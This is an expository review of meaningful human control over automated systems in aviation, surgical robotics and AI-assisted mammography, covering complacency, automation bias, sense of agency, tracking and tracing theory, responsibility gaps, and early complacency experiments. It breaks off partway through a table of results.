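# Meaningful Human Control in Aviation, Robotics and Healthcare: Complacency, Reduced Agency and Blurred Responsibility

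## Human control when a machine does most of the work

People have meaningful human control over an automated system when they control it well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from a debate about weapons. Researchers now apply it to many kinds of work in which a machine does most of a task while a person watches, approves or corrects. Aviation, robotics and healthcare all include such work.

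The two pilots of an airliner have chosen an approach to a runway and entered it into the flight computer. The autopilot steers along the path and an automatic throttle holds the speed, while the pilots watch the instruments and the runway, ready to take the controls. On almost every flight they have nothing to correct.

In an operating room, a robot is sewing two ends of intestine together by itself. Its software has planned each stitch from camera images. The surgeon has approved the plan and stands close by, able to stop the robot and finish by hand.

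A radiologist is reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. An AI program has already analysed the image and marked one spot or none. The radiologist decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

Each of these people is there partly in case the machine is wrong. It is an open question how well anyone can do that job and how fair it is to blame them when they fail.

### What the machine does and what remains

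The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to carry out. This covers everything from a thermostat to a robot surgeon, so engineers need finer distinctions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can be high on one function and low on another. The level of automation is how much of this work the machine does. An older ten-step scale gave a whole system a single number, which poorly distinguishes a machine that gathers information for the pilot from one that steers.

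The three scenes come out quite differently:

| Scene | Sensing | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach on autopilot | Aircraft sensors; pilots also look outside | Flight computer; pilots cross-check | Pilots choose the approach, autopilot chooses each correction | Autopilot and automatic throttle |
| Robot suturing | Robot's cameras; surgeon also watches | Software | Software plans the stitches, surgeon approves | Robot |
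| Mammogram with AI | X-ray machine | AI program and radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |

By this measure, the radiologist has kept the most control. But if the radiologist lets the program's mark settle the matter, the decision is only nominally theirs. The scheme describes how a designer has divided the work, which may differ from what people end up doing. Parasuraman and his co-authors recognized this, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They made its effect on human performance the main test of a design, ahead of the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

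Robot builders use another set of terms to describe how closely a person is involved in control. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) describes a spectrum from manual to supervisory control. Under manual control, the person directs every movement and the machine adds no help. A surgeon in New York was working near the manual end in 2001 when he removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg through a robot that sent back pictures but no sense of touch. Under supervisory control, the machine carries out the task while a person sets the goals, monitors, and intervenes when needed. The rovers on Mars work this way because radio signals take minutes to arrive. Controllers on Earth specify where a rover should go, and the rover finds its own way there.

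Shared control lies between the two, with a person and a machine acting on the same task at the same time. For instance, a driver and a car's steering system may both push on the steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the car is about to do. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this from traded control, where person and machine take turns, and names aviation as one of the best-known examples of trading. The crew on approach therefore supervise while all goes well, but if something fails they must take over the flying at once, with no overlap. The surgeon beside the robot is in much the same position.

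The radiologist fits badly into this spectrum. Abbink and colleagues exclude decision-support systems from shared control because such systems inform a person but do not act. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses "shared control" more loosely, for any arrangement in which people and computers decide or act jointly. "Decision support" is probably the clearer name for the mammogram case. The radiologist already looks at every image and has to be willing to disagree with the system, whereas the pilots have to notice that something has gone wrong.

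### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervising automation is hard. It is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the rest. Those tasks include the rare, abnormal and difficult cases, which the operator now handles with less practice than before.

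Bainbridge explains that operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice repeatedly overshoots and corrects, and cannot easily tell whether strange readings come from the fault or from their own handling. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process fades too, since people remember what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by controlling it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

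The operator has also lost track of the plant's current state. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency does not have time to do this.

Bainbridge, drawing on earlier vigilance research, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace this constant watching, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Plant owners install computers because computers make certain decisions faster than a person can and take more into account. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is hard to see why the operator's judgement should be adequate even for this, since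 the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

She mainly recommended that operators have some hands-on control in every shift, or else time on a simulator, and that automatic systems "fail obviously". She did not think these remedies would solve everything. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. The most successful systems may also need the most spending on training, because they rarely need a person and their operators get so little experience on the job.

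This argument rests on empirical premises that may not hold equally everywhere. It fits the pilots and the surgeon better than the radiologist, who still reads every image and so keeps practising, at least as long as they judge the images independently. Automation may also make passengers and patients safer overall if the machine fails rarely enough, even though the person monitoring it has become worse at rescuing them.

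### Three problems

Complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, so that its failures are missed or caught late. Judging someone complacent therefore requires a standard for how often they should check. A pilot who seldom looks at a very reliable instrument may be using their attention sensibly. Automation bias is a related problem in which people follow a machine's advice, or rely on the absence of an alert, against other available evidence. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow but dismiss it because the detection program has not marked it. Both problems are at their worst with a silent failure, an automation error that comes with no alarm or warning. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

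*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) defines the sense of agency as a feeling of control over actions and their consequences. Someone who flips a switch and sees the room brighten feels that they caused it. The worry is that automation weakens this feeling, so that a surgeon who watches a robot place stitches no longer feels that the stitches are their own work. Psychologists care about this partly because whether people feel they caused something affects whether they accept responsibility for it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with artificial agents, describes self-agency as a basis for legal responsibility.

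But the sense of agency is a feeling, and it can be mistaken. The surgeon might feel detached from a robot that would stop at a touch, or feel in charge of one that would not stop in time. According to *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, research has also concentrated on bodily movements and their effects, such as pressing a piano key and hearing the note. That focus suits the surgeon and the pilots reasonably well, but it is less clear what the findings imply for the radiologist, who contributes a judgement.

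The remaining problem is blurred responsibility. When something goes wrong, it is unclear who should answer for it, and people may assign blame unfairly.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Responsibility is blurred partly because the word has several meanings. Douer and Meyer separate role, causal, legal and moral responsibility, a division that owes much to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose scheme is the subject of *Hart on Responsibility*. Hart told a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone aboard. The captain had role responsibility for the passengers and crew because their safety was his job. He had causal responsibility for the loss because his drinking caused it. He is legally responsible if a court may punish him or make him pay, and morally responsible if he deserves blame, which depends partly on whether he was in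 his right mind.

In the story, all of this falls on the captain. If he were sober and a capable autopilot ran the ship aground, his duties would be the same, but his own decisions might have had very little effect on the outcome. Douer and Meyer describe several ways this can happen. The captain may lack the authority to do what his role demands. He may have the authority but be unable to use it well because he cannot see what the system is doing. Or he may be free to override the autopilot at any moment, but overriding would hardly change the odds of a wreck, given how the autopilot and the sea behave. In each case, a court might still hold him fully liable.

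When a machine does most of the work, it can leave a responsibility gap, a situation in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible. It can also make someone a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term is named after the part of a car that crumples in a collision. The two can easily occur together, because when nobody clearly deserves the blame, the person nearest the controls is the easiest one to give it to.

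### From weapons to cars, and the claim about other sectors

Meaningful human control is a proposal for preventing both outcomes. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the term's prominence to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that began calling in 2013 for a legal requirement of such control over individual attacks by autonomous weapons. Supporters argued that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, with no real understanding, is not meaningfully in control. Philosophers and engineers later applied the idea to automated driving and set two conditions for it. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, is that someone who understands the system can answer for it.

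*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) states that complacency, reduced agency and blurred responsibility "recur as central challenges" across aviation, robotics and healthcare. The paper reports a driving-simulator experiment and supports this broader claim with two references for each problem. The claim may well be true, but it needs checking in each sector because working conditions differ. Airline pilots work in pairs and rehearse failures, surgeons can often pause a robot whereas drivers cannot pause traffic, and radiologists do not have to take over a moving machine.

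Evidence about human control of automated systems comes from several kinds of sources, each with its own limits. In an experiment, the researcher decides when the machine fails and can therefore test whether automation causes people to miss the failure, but the failures usually come far more often than in real service and the volunteers have nothing at stake. Studies in which people read about an accident and assign blame show what onlookers think, which may be unjust. Records from clinics and cockpits cover real patients and real flights, but a hospital tends to change many other things in the year it buys a new system, which makes the system's effect hard to isolate. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure almost second by second, but they mostly see cases that ended badly, so those cases alone can't provide a failure rate. Attempts to measure control directly often rely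 on asking people how much control they felt they had, and George and colleagues caution that drivers may feel in control when they have little real power over the outcome. Rules and standards show what regulators expect from the person on watch, but regulators need the other kinds of evidence to learn whether a person can meet those expectations.

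## What makes control meaningful: the theory and its critics

Campaigners against autonomous weapons were demanding meaningful human control before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted an account that engineers could turn into design requirements for weapons, cars and other machines. The tracking and tracing conditions come from their paper.

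### Why a person in the loop is not enough

A system has a human "in the loop" when a person takes part in its operation, for instance by approving each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this guarantees very little. The person may influence one part of the process but not another that matters more. They may also have too little information, or too few options, to do anything useful.

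Even a large causal influence may not be enough for meaningful control. A surgeon who can stop a suturing robot at any moment has great influence over the operation. But if the surgeon wrongly believes that the robot's software detects bleeding, they may see no reason to stop the robot when bleeding starts.

The law makes a similar distinction. Some forms of liability require only a causal link between a person and a harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislator could make the person on watch answerable for whatever the machine does, but if that person had no real chance to prevent the harm, the rule would create a moral crumple zone. It would be unfair, and courts might find it hard to enforce.

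### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophy of free will to describe the right kind of control. Some philosophers believe that people are responsible for an action only if their choice did not result from ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, provided they had rational control over it. This view suits a theory about machines because it does not make responsibility depend on a special power that humans have and machines lack. People can remain responsible when a machine makes a decision, depending on how the machine's behaviour relates to the people around it.

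The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control". The process that leads to an action has to respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason to act differently would usually change what the person does. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and agree that they ought to go out, but be unable to act on that reason because of their fear.

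The process also has to be the person's own. They must believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to them because of this. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and cannot blame the coin for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well but does not meet this condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

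Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating a machine as part of the process through which people decide and act. The autopilot is then part of how the crew land the aircraft, and one can ask whether crew and autopilot together respond to reasons, and whether anybody owns what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support this step with the contested view that the human mind extends into its tools. The step probably does not need that view, since people have always been responsible for what they do with tools, wherever the mind ends.

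### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Nozick's test for knowledge is whether your belief would have changed if the facts had. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. You go to make coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off the television, sure that he has won. In fact, rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same players. Play resumes later and Federer does win. Your belief was true, but it was not knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

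A machine can fail this test while appearing to work well. One image classifier correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in its test pictures, but it relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs had. A mammogram program could go wrong in the same way if most of its training images of cancer came from one hospital's X-ray machine. It might then respond to traces of that machine, and its score on similar images would not reveal the problem. Tracking does not require perfection, but someone has to decide how reliable the system must be for its purpose.

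The condition requires the system both to get the facts right and to respond to what people have reason to want. If a vehicle strays onto the runway, an autopilot may keep following the approach path accurately, while the crew see the vehicle and climb away. Aircraft and crew together have tracked the reason to avoid a collision, though the autopilot alone did not. In this theory, complacency threatens meaningful control because when a crew stop checking, the system loses the part that would have responded to that reason.

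Tracking can also depend on what the crew know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. A crew who know about the error can still work out the fuel level from it, but a new crew who haven't been told cannot.

The theory has no general rule for whose reasons count. They might be those of the operator, the designer or the legislators who wrote the traffic rules, depending on the case. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Similarly, a hospital could use its suturing robot only where the cameras have a clear view of the tissue.

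One of their examples fits the definition poorly. A commander uses an autonomous weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot obey the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon satisfies both conditions, since it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. Meaningful control therefore does not guarantee good conduct. But if the relevant reasons are always those of whoever deploys the system, tracking is much easier to satisfy than the phrase "relevant moral reasons" suggests. A hospital that bought a mammogram program purely to save money could say that the program tracked its reasons very well.

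### Tracing

Drunk driving illustrates the idea behind tracing. The driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink while knowing they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases that involve several people and a machine. Under their tracing condition, at least one person who designs or works with the system must understand, or be "in the position to understand", what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in the position to understand, that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

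They illustrate this with the collision-avoidance systems on airliners, which coordinate an escape when two aircraft come dangerously close. Pilots normally defer to the system because they have only seconds, but they may override it, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs. It would be odd to rest all of a pilot's responsibility on those few seconds, so Van den Hoven places some of it earlier. Pilots should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and the system then prevents them from acting as they should, they can be to blame for skipping it. If the pilot could not have found the problem, responsibility may lie with the engineers, inspectors or mechanics the pilot relied on. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that pilots can inspect.

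The requirement that one person have both kinds of understanding can go unmet even when everyone means well, leaving a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it properly, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a hospital. A software company might know that its program performs poorly on dense breast tissue but regard the radiologist as the one who decides, while the radiologist accepts that role without knowing about the weakness.

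How much protection this gives depends on what "in the position to understand" means. A company could send the hospital a 300-page manual and claim that every radiologist was now in that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably reject this claim, because they stress that people do not acquire an ability just because a procedure requires it. They also see tracing as a way to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, and not only as a way to find someone to blame.

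### Four properties and three scenes

These conditions are still too abstract to build from. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to bring them closer to engineering by proposing four properties that a system should have. The group, which included van den Hoven and drew on engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, brainstormed the properties from the two conditions. They did not test whether systems with these properties are safer or leave responsibility clearer. They consider all four necessary, though not sufficient, so a system that entirely lacks one is not under meaningful human control. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Their examples are automated cars and AI-based hiring, so applying the properties to the autopilot, the suturing robot and the mammogram takes some interpretation.

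A **moral operational design domain** is the stated set of situations in which a system both can and ought to operate. Car engineers already list the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the "ought" because a hammer can injure someone but should not be used for that. The system should also stay within the domain.

The autopilot does well here because manufacturers and airlines set wind and visibility limits for automatic approaches, and some aircraft have software that blocks commands that would take them outside their safe range. A hospital could write a similar list for the suturing robot, covering the kinds of tissue it can sew. The conditions under which it ought to operate might also include the patient's consent and the presence of a surgeon who can finish by hand. Limits for the mammogram program are harder to set. Its maker can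 state which patients and X-ray machines it suits, but deciding how it ought to operate also involves deciding how many false alarms are worth one cancer found early, and people disagree about that. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that such boundaries will stay blurred, and want people rather than software to decide when to cross them.

To have **compatible representations**, the people and the machine need matching pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. This is the autopilot's weak point, because a crew may believe that the automatic throttle is holding their speed when it is in a mode that does not. The surgeon can at least compare the robot's planned stitches with the tissue, though the robot may have no information about whether the surgeon is paying attention. The radiologist needs to know whether an unmarked image means that the program found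 nothing suspicious or that the image was too poor to analyse. The program may also have no record of an old operation that explains a shadow. Unless the display and the training address these gaps, the mammogram scene lacks this property.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that people's **ability and authority match their responsibility**, an idea they take from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on human-machine systems. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Ability includes time and tools as well as skill. The pilots have full authority over the aircraft, but their ability changes during the flight. If the autopilot fails at cruising altitude, they usually have time to work out what is wrong, but just above the runway they may have only a second or two. The same crew could therefore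 meet the requirement early in the approach but not at the end. The surgeon can usually pause the robot and think, and meets the requirement as long as they can still sew well by hand.

The radiologist has the authority to ignore the program and, in principle, the ability to do so. But that authority may be nominal if the hospital allows very little time per image or demands a written justification for every disagreement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have the same worry about a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations.

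**Explicit links to people who know they are responsible.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and it should be easy to find the human decisions behind any outcome afterwards. The paper acknowledges that this may demand more than tracing did. Airliners come closest because they record flight data and cockpit sound, but these recordings do not show why a programmer made a certain choice years earlier. A suturing robot could log each stitch and each approval. A hospital could similarly log the program's mark and the radiologist's decision, but this would not show whether the mark changed the radiologist's mind unless the radiologist also recorded an opinion before seeing it.

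More automation does not mean worse results in these examples. The radiologist has handed over the least work, but there are problems with every property in the mammogram example, while the aircraft flies itself and does well on two. Aviation has had decades to write down limits and record what happens, but a hospital that installs an image-reading program may have done neither.

### Four kinds of responsibility gap

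The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was writing about machines that change their own rules while in use, so that nobody can predict or control them well enough to answer for what they do. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term covers four separate problems, which also arise because systems are opaque and complex. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) set out the definitions of these problems in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*.

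- The *culpability gap* is the risk that nobody can legitimately be blamed for a harm. For example, a robot's stitches come apart although the surgeon approved a plan that looked sound and the engineers had tested the robot properly.
- The *moral accountability gap* is a loss of people's ability to understand their own behaviour and explain it to one another. A radiologist who calls a patient back because of the program's mark may be unable to tell a colleague what was suspicious about the image.
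- The *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation for a decision by a public agency. A national screening service that let a program decide whom to recall could create one.
- The *active responsibility gap* is the risk that people who design or use a system are not aware, capable or motivated enough to meet their obligations. A crew who have come to treat monitoring as a formality are in this position.

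The active responsibility gap can exist for years before anyone is hurt. Complacency seems to belong mainly here, and so would a weakened sense of agency if it made people care less about the outcome. The other three gaps are closer to the usual meaning of blurred responsibility. The gaps also call for different remedies. An explanation of the program's mark might help the radiologist talk to a colleague, but it would do little for a bored crew. Calvert and colleagues note that an accountability gap can also come from a lack of incentives or institutional room for people to explain themselves, which better software would not provide.

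### What each sector has made of the theory

Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues argued in a 2019 paper that a surgeon's control takes a different form as the robot does more (described and quoted in Hille, Hummel and Braun, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, 2023). The surgeon directs the movements of a robot that has no autonomy, but monitors an autonomous robot and selects one of the strategies it has generated. Ficuciello and colleagues use the word "meaningful" to rule out a "perfunctory validation of robotic actions", in which the surgeon has neither the time nor the grounds for an informed judgement. By that standard, one approval at the start may not be enough for the suturing robot, because tissue can move after the surgeon has approved the plan.

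Ficuciello and colleagues divide the duties of control among doctors, hospitals, insurers, engineers and manufacturers. Surgeons might be responsible for damage the robot caused if they neglected their own share, and could use having carried it out as a defence. The paper also allows an exception for some emergencies, when it may be better for the patient if the robot acts without human control. This seems right, but it means meaningful human control can give way to other values.

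Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, base meaningful human control instead on the "internal morality of medicine". The phrase comes from the medical ethicists Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine is defined by its aim, the good of the sick person. For Pellegrino, a clinician has to ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two questions, but the third requires practical wisdom and a public commitment to care for the sick, which on this view only a person can have. Meaningful human control is then the set of institutional conditions that let a clinician exercise that wisdom.

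They derive five requirements:

1. Clinical judgement takes priority over the AI's output.
2. Nobody forces clinicians to follow the AI.
3. Clinicians can trace and understand its output well enough to judge when to rely on it.
4. Patients know when AI is involved.
5. Clinicians choose which of the available tools to use in a given case.

Several of these apply to the mammogram. A mark, or its absence, should not settle the diagnosis. The radiologist should know how well the program performed in validation, how it tends to fail and which groups of people its training images came from. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also object to software that moves on automatically when the radiologist agrees and requires a justification only when they disagree. Disagreeing then takes more effort than agreeing, even though no rule forces the radiologist to agree.

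This account is narrower than the original theory, which also allowed for control through designers and legislators. It places the decisive act in a face-to-face meeting between clinician and patient. That suits a discussion about cancer treatment much better than screening, where the radiologist may never meet the woman whose image they are reading. The last requirement is also debatable. Omeljančiuk and colleagues do not think a patient's right to refuse treatment includes a right to limit the clinician's choice of diagnostic tools. Some writers reviewed by Hille and colleagues would give patients a larger share of control, for instance as joint managers of their own data.

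*When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) addresses the legal side of the mammogram case by discussing a doctor who misses a cancer because an imaging system failed to indicate it. It proposes extending to AI the "principle of confidence", which already lets members of a team assume that the others are doing their jobs properly until there are clear signs that someone is not. Under this principle, a doctor could rely on an AI system in normal use, but would have a duty to contradict it when there were concrete reasons for doubt. The principle would not protect a doctor who used the system outside its approved purpose.

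This would spare the radiologist from answering for every error the program makes. But Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that the doctor has to examine the system's conclusion to notice signs of an error, and a doctor who is entitled to trust it has less reason to examine it. There may also be no signs to notice if the failure is silent.

Calvert and colleagues spend about a page on what designers of automated cars can learn from aviation. They credit airline safety partly to gradual automation developed with its users, and to systematic training and incident reporting. They contrast this with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know the aircraft had a new automatic control system. For the pilots, that is a clear failure of tracing, though Calvert and colleagues do not apply the two conditions to the cockpit. They conclude that aviation's experience strengthens the case for meaningful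 human control. It would be equally fair to conclude that aviation achieved much of what the theory requires without using it, by studying how people and machines work together.

### How far healthcare has taken up the idea

Hille and colleagues studied what writers on healthcare mean by meaningful human control. They searched five databases for texts published by 27 September 2021 that used the phrase together with a health-related word, and found 583 records. They also went through an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines. After removing duplicates, inaccessible texts and those that mentioned health only in passing, they had 42 records. They then coded 168 passages for such things as who was supposed to exercise control and why.

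In 28 of the 42 records, the discussion of meaningful human control ran to only one or two paragraphs, and in 124 of the 168 passages the author gave no purpose for it. Writers who discussed the conditions for control agreed that tracking and tracing were central, but only 8 of the 42 records mentioned them. Even so, writers endorsed meaningful human control as a guiding principle in 59 passages, often without explaining what it was, and criticised it in only 6.

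More than 80% of the records dated from 2019 or later, so the discussion was still new when the search ended, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues show that it has developed since. The search would also have missed work on the same problem under a different name, such as "human oversight". The review is therefore good evidence of how the phrase is used, but weaker evidence of how carefully hospitals or medical ethicists have thought about control.

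Hille and colleagues propose dividing the work of control into enabling, exercising and evaluating it. For the mammogram program, enabling control would include designing a display that shows the program's limits and giving radiologists time to disagree with it. Radiologists would exercise control by reading the image. Evaluating control would mean checking whether they depart from the program when they should. When the literature named anyone, it usually named designers as enabling control and clinicians as exercising it, and it hardly discussed who should evaluate it. Without evaluation, a hospital would not know whether its radiologists' control was more than nominal.

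They also warn of a "labelling gap", in which an institution uses the label of meaningful human control to justify a system that it should not be using. Clinicians are usually thought to be responsible for an outcome only if they had meaningful control over it, but the review suggests that they and others may also be responsible for making sure that such control exists. A radiologist who knows that nobody has time to check the program's marks, and keeps quiet, may be at fault before any patient comes to harm.

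### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings. "Human" could refer to the person at the controls, the designer, the government or even the patient. "Control" could apply to the training data, to each output or to the decision to use the system at all. "Meaningful" might describe the quality of the control, or it might restrict who is qualified to exercise it. Two people could agree that a mammogram program needs meaningful human control even though one wants a radiologist to check every image and the other wants a regulator to approve the software.

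Defenders can reply that some of this openness is deliberate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that whose reasons a system should track depends on the system and the circumstances, so it cannot be decided in advance. Disagreements about which reasons are relevant are moral disagreements, and a sharper definition would not remove them. This is a fair defence of anyone who goes on to name the people, reasons and decisions they have in mind, but most of the health literature in the Hille review did not name them.

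The philosophers Daniel Tigard and Ezio Di Nucci argue that medicine has no responsibility gap to fill, according to Giubilini (2025) in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. On their view, a doctor who decides to rely on an opaque program is responsible for that decision. Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands and are often unaware of their own biases, but people still hold them responsible.

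Giubilini shows that this argument depends on what "responsible" means. He uses the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not blameworthy, but he is *answerable*. He had a duty not to hit people and he did hit someone, so he owes the family an explanation and perhaps an apology. A radiologist who misses a cancer because of a faulty program may be in the same position. The radiologist has to explain what happened, and "I used a program that is more accurate than I am" might be a good explanation.

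Benjamin Lang and colleagues, whom Giubilini also discusses, reply that this assumes the point at issue, that using the more accurate program is enough to fulfil a doctor's duty of care. They would have developers, doctors and others jointly take on responsibility for the remaining gaps. Omeljančiuk and colleagues agree with a related claim, that responsibility in hospitals was always shared. But they point out that each member of a medical team can in principle explain what they contributed, and the others can question it. There may be nobody who can explain what an opaque program contributed, or answer questions about it.

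The claim that medicine has no gap therefore seems correct about answerability, at least where the doctor chose the program. It is weaker where the hospital bought the program and built it into the daily routine, because the radiologist made no real decision to rely on it. The claim also does not address the active responsibility gap, since someone may have to explain a missed cancer that no one was in a position to prevent.

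The hardest objection for the framework is that a person who monitors a better machine may add no real control. Bainbridge raised the same doubt about operators who check a computer's decisions. Oversight can even do harm. Suppose a program gets 20 cases in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but wrongly overrules the program in 2% of the 980 cases it got right. The reviewer removes 10 mistakes and adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 30. Douer and Meyer raise a related objection using a measure of causal responsibility from information theory.

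One reply is that people contribute more than accuracy. Verdicchio and Perin concede that some systems may already be at least as accurate as doctors, but they argue for keeping a doctor involved, mainly because attackers can manipulate the software and patients have a right to an explanation. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that clinicians have a duty to consult a more accurate program but not to defer to it, because accuracy does not settle what should be done for a particular patient. These are good reasons to have a doctor discuss treatment with the patient, but less convincing reasons to let a radiologist overrule the program about whether a shadow is a tumour, where accuracy is most of what matters.

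A better answer within the framework is that control need not belong to the person on watch. The people who choose the program, set its threshold, track its error rate and withdraw it when it fails may have far more influence over what happens to patients than the radiologist does. If they understand the program and accept that they are accountable for it, the system could satisfy both conditions even when the radiologist rarely changes the result. But a hospital that relied on its managers for control would have to reduce the radiologist's responsibility to match, and could not go on treating the radiologist as the one to blame.

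## Experiments on people who miss automation failures

People who supervise a machine have limited attention and usually have other uses for it. Pilots on approach could check their speed every two seconds. But if the automatic throttle held the right speed on their last thousand approaches, they will almost certainly learn nothing new from another look, and it takes time from the radio, the checklist and the runway. People learn where looking is useful. They look often at things that change a lot or matter a lot, and less often at things that take effort to check. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several studies in which people looked at the raw readings less often when automation was running than when they did the task by hand.

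Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error when a machine fails. A supervisor makes an omission error by missing a problem that the machine didn't flag, and a commission error by following its wrong advice. For example, a radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour that the program left unmarked, and a commission error by recalling a healthy patient because of a stray mark. The two errors may have different causes. People who make an omission error usually haven't looked, whereas people who make a commission error may have looked and then trusted the machine over what they saw.

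To study these errors, researchers plant failures in the machine and count how many people notice.

### Students and pilots with cockpit aids

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Forty non-pilot volunteers flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engines for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some volunteers and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

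After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose routine changed in reliability caught about four fifths. But when watching for malfunctions was the volunteers' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability changed.

In this experiment, people became complacent only when the machine behaved steadily and they had other tasks to do. An airliner's crew works under both conditions. A surgeon who only watches a robot sew is closer to the single-task condition, but Bainbridge put the limit on effective watching at half an hour, so the surgeon might still start to miss failures during a long operation.

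The psychologist Linda Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, and described the results in her final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* In a simulated flying task, 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

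Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall. Skitka's averages can be broken down by type of event:

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
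|---|---|---|---|
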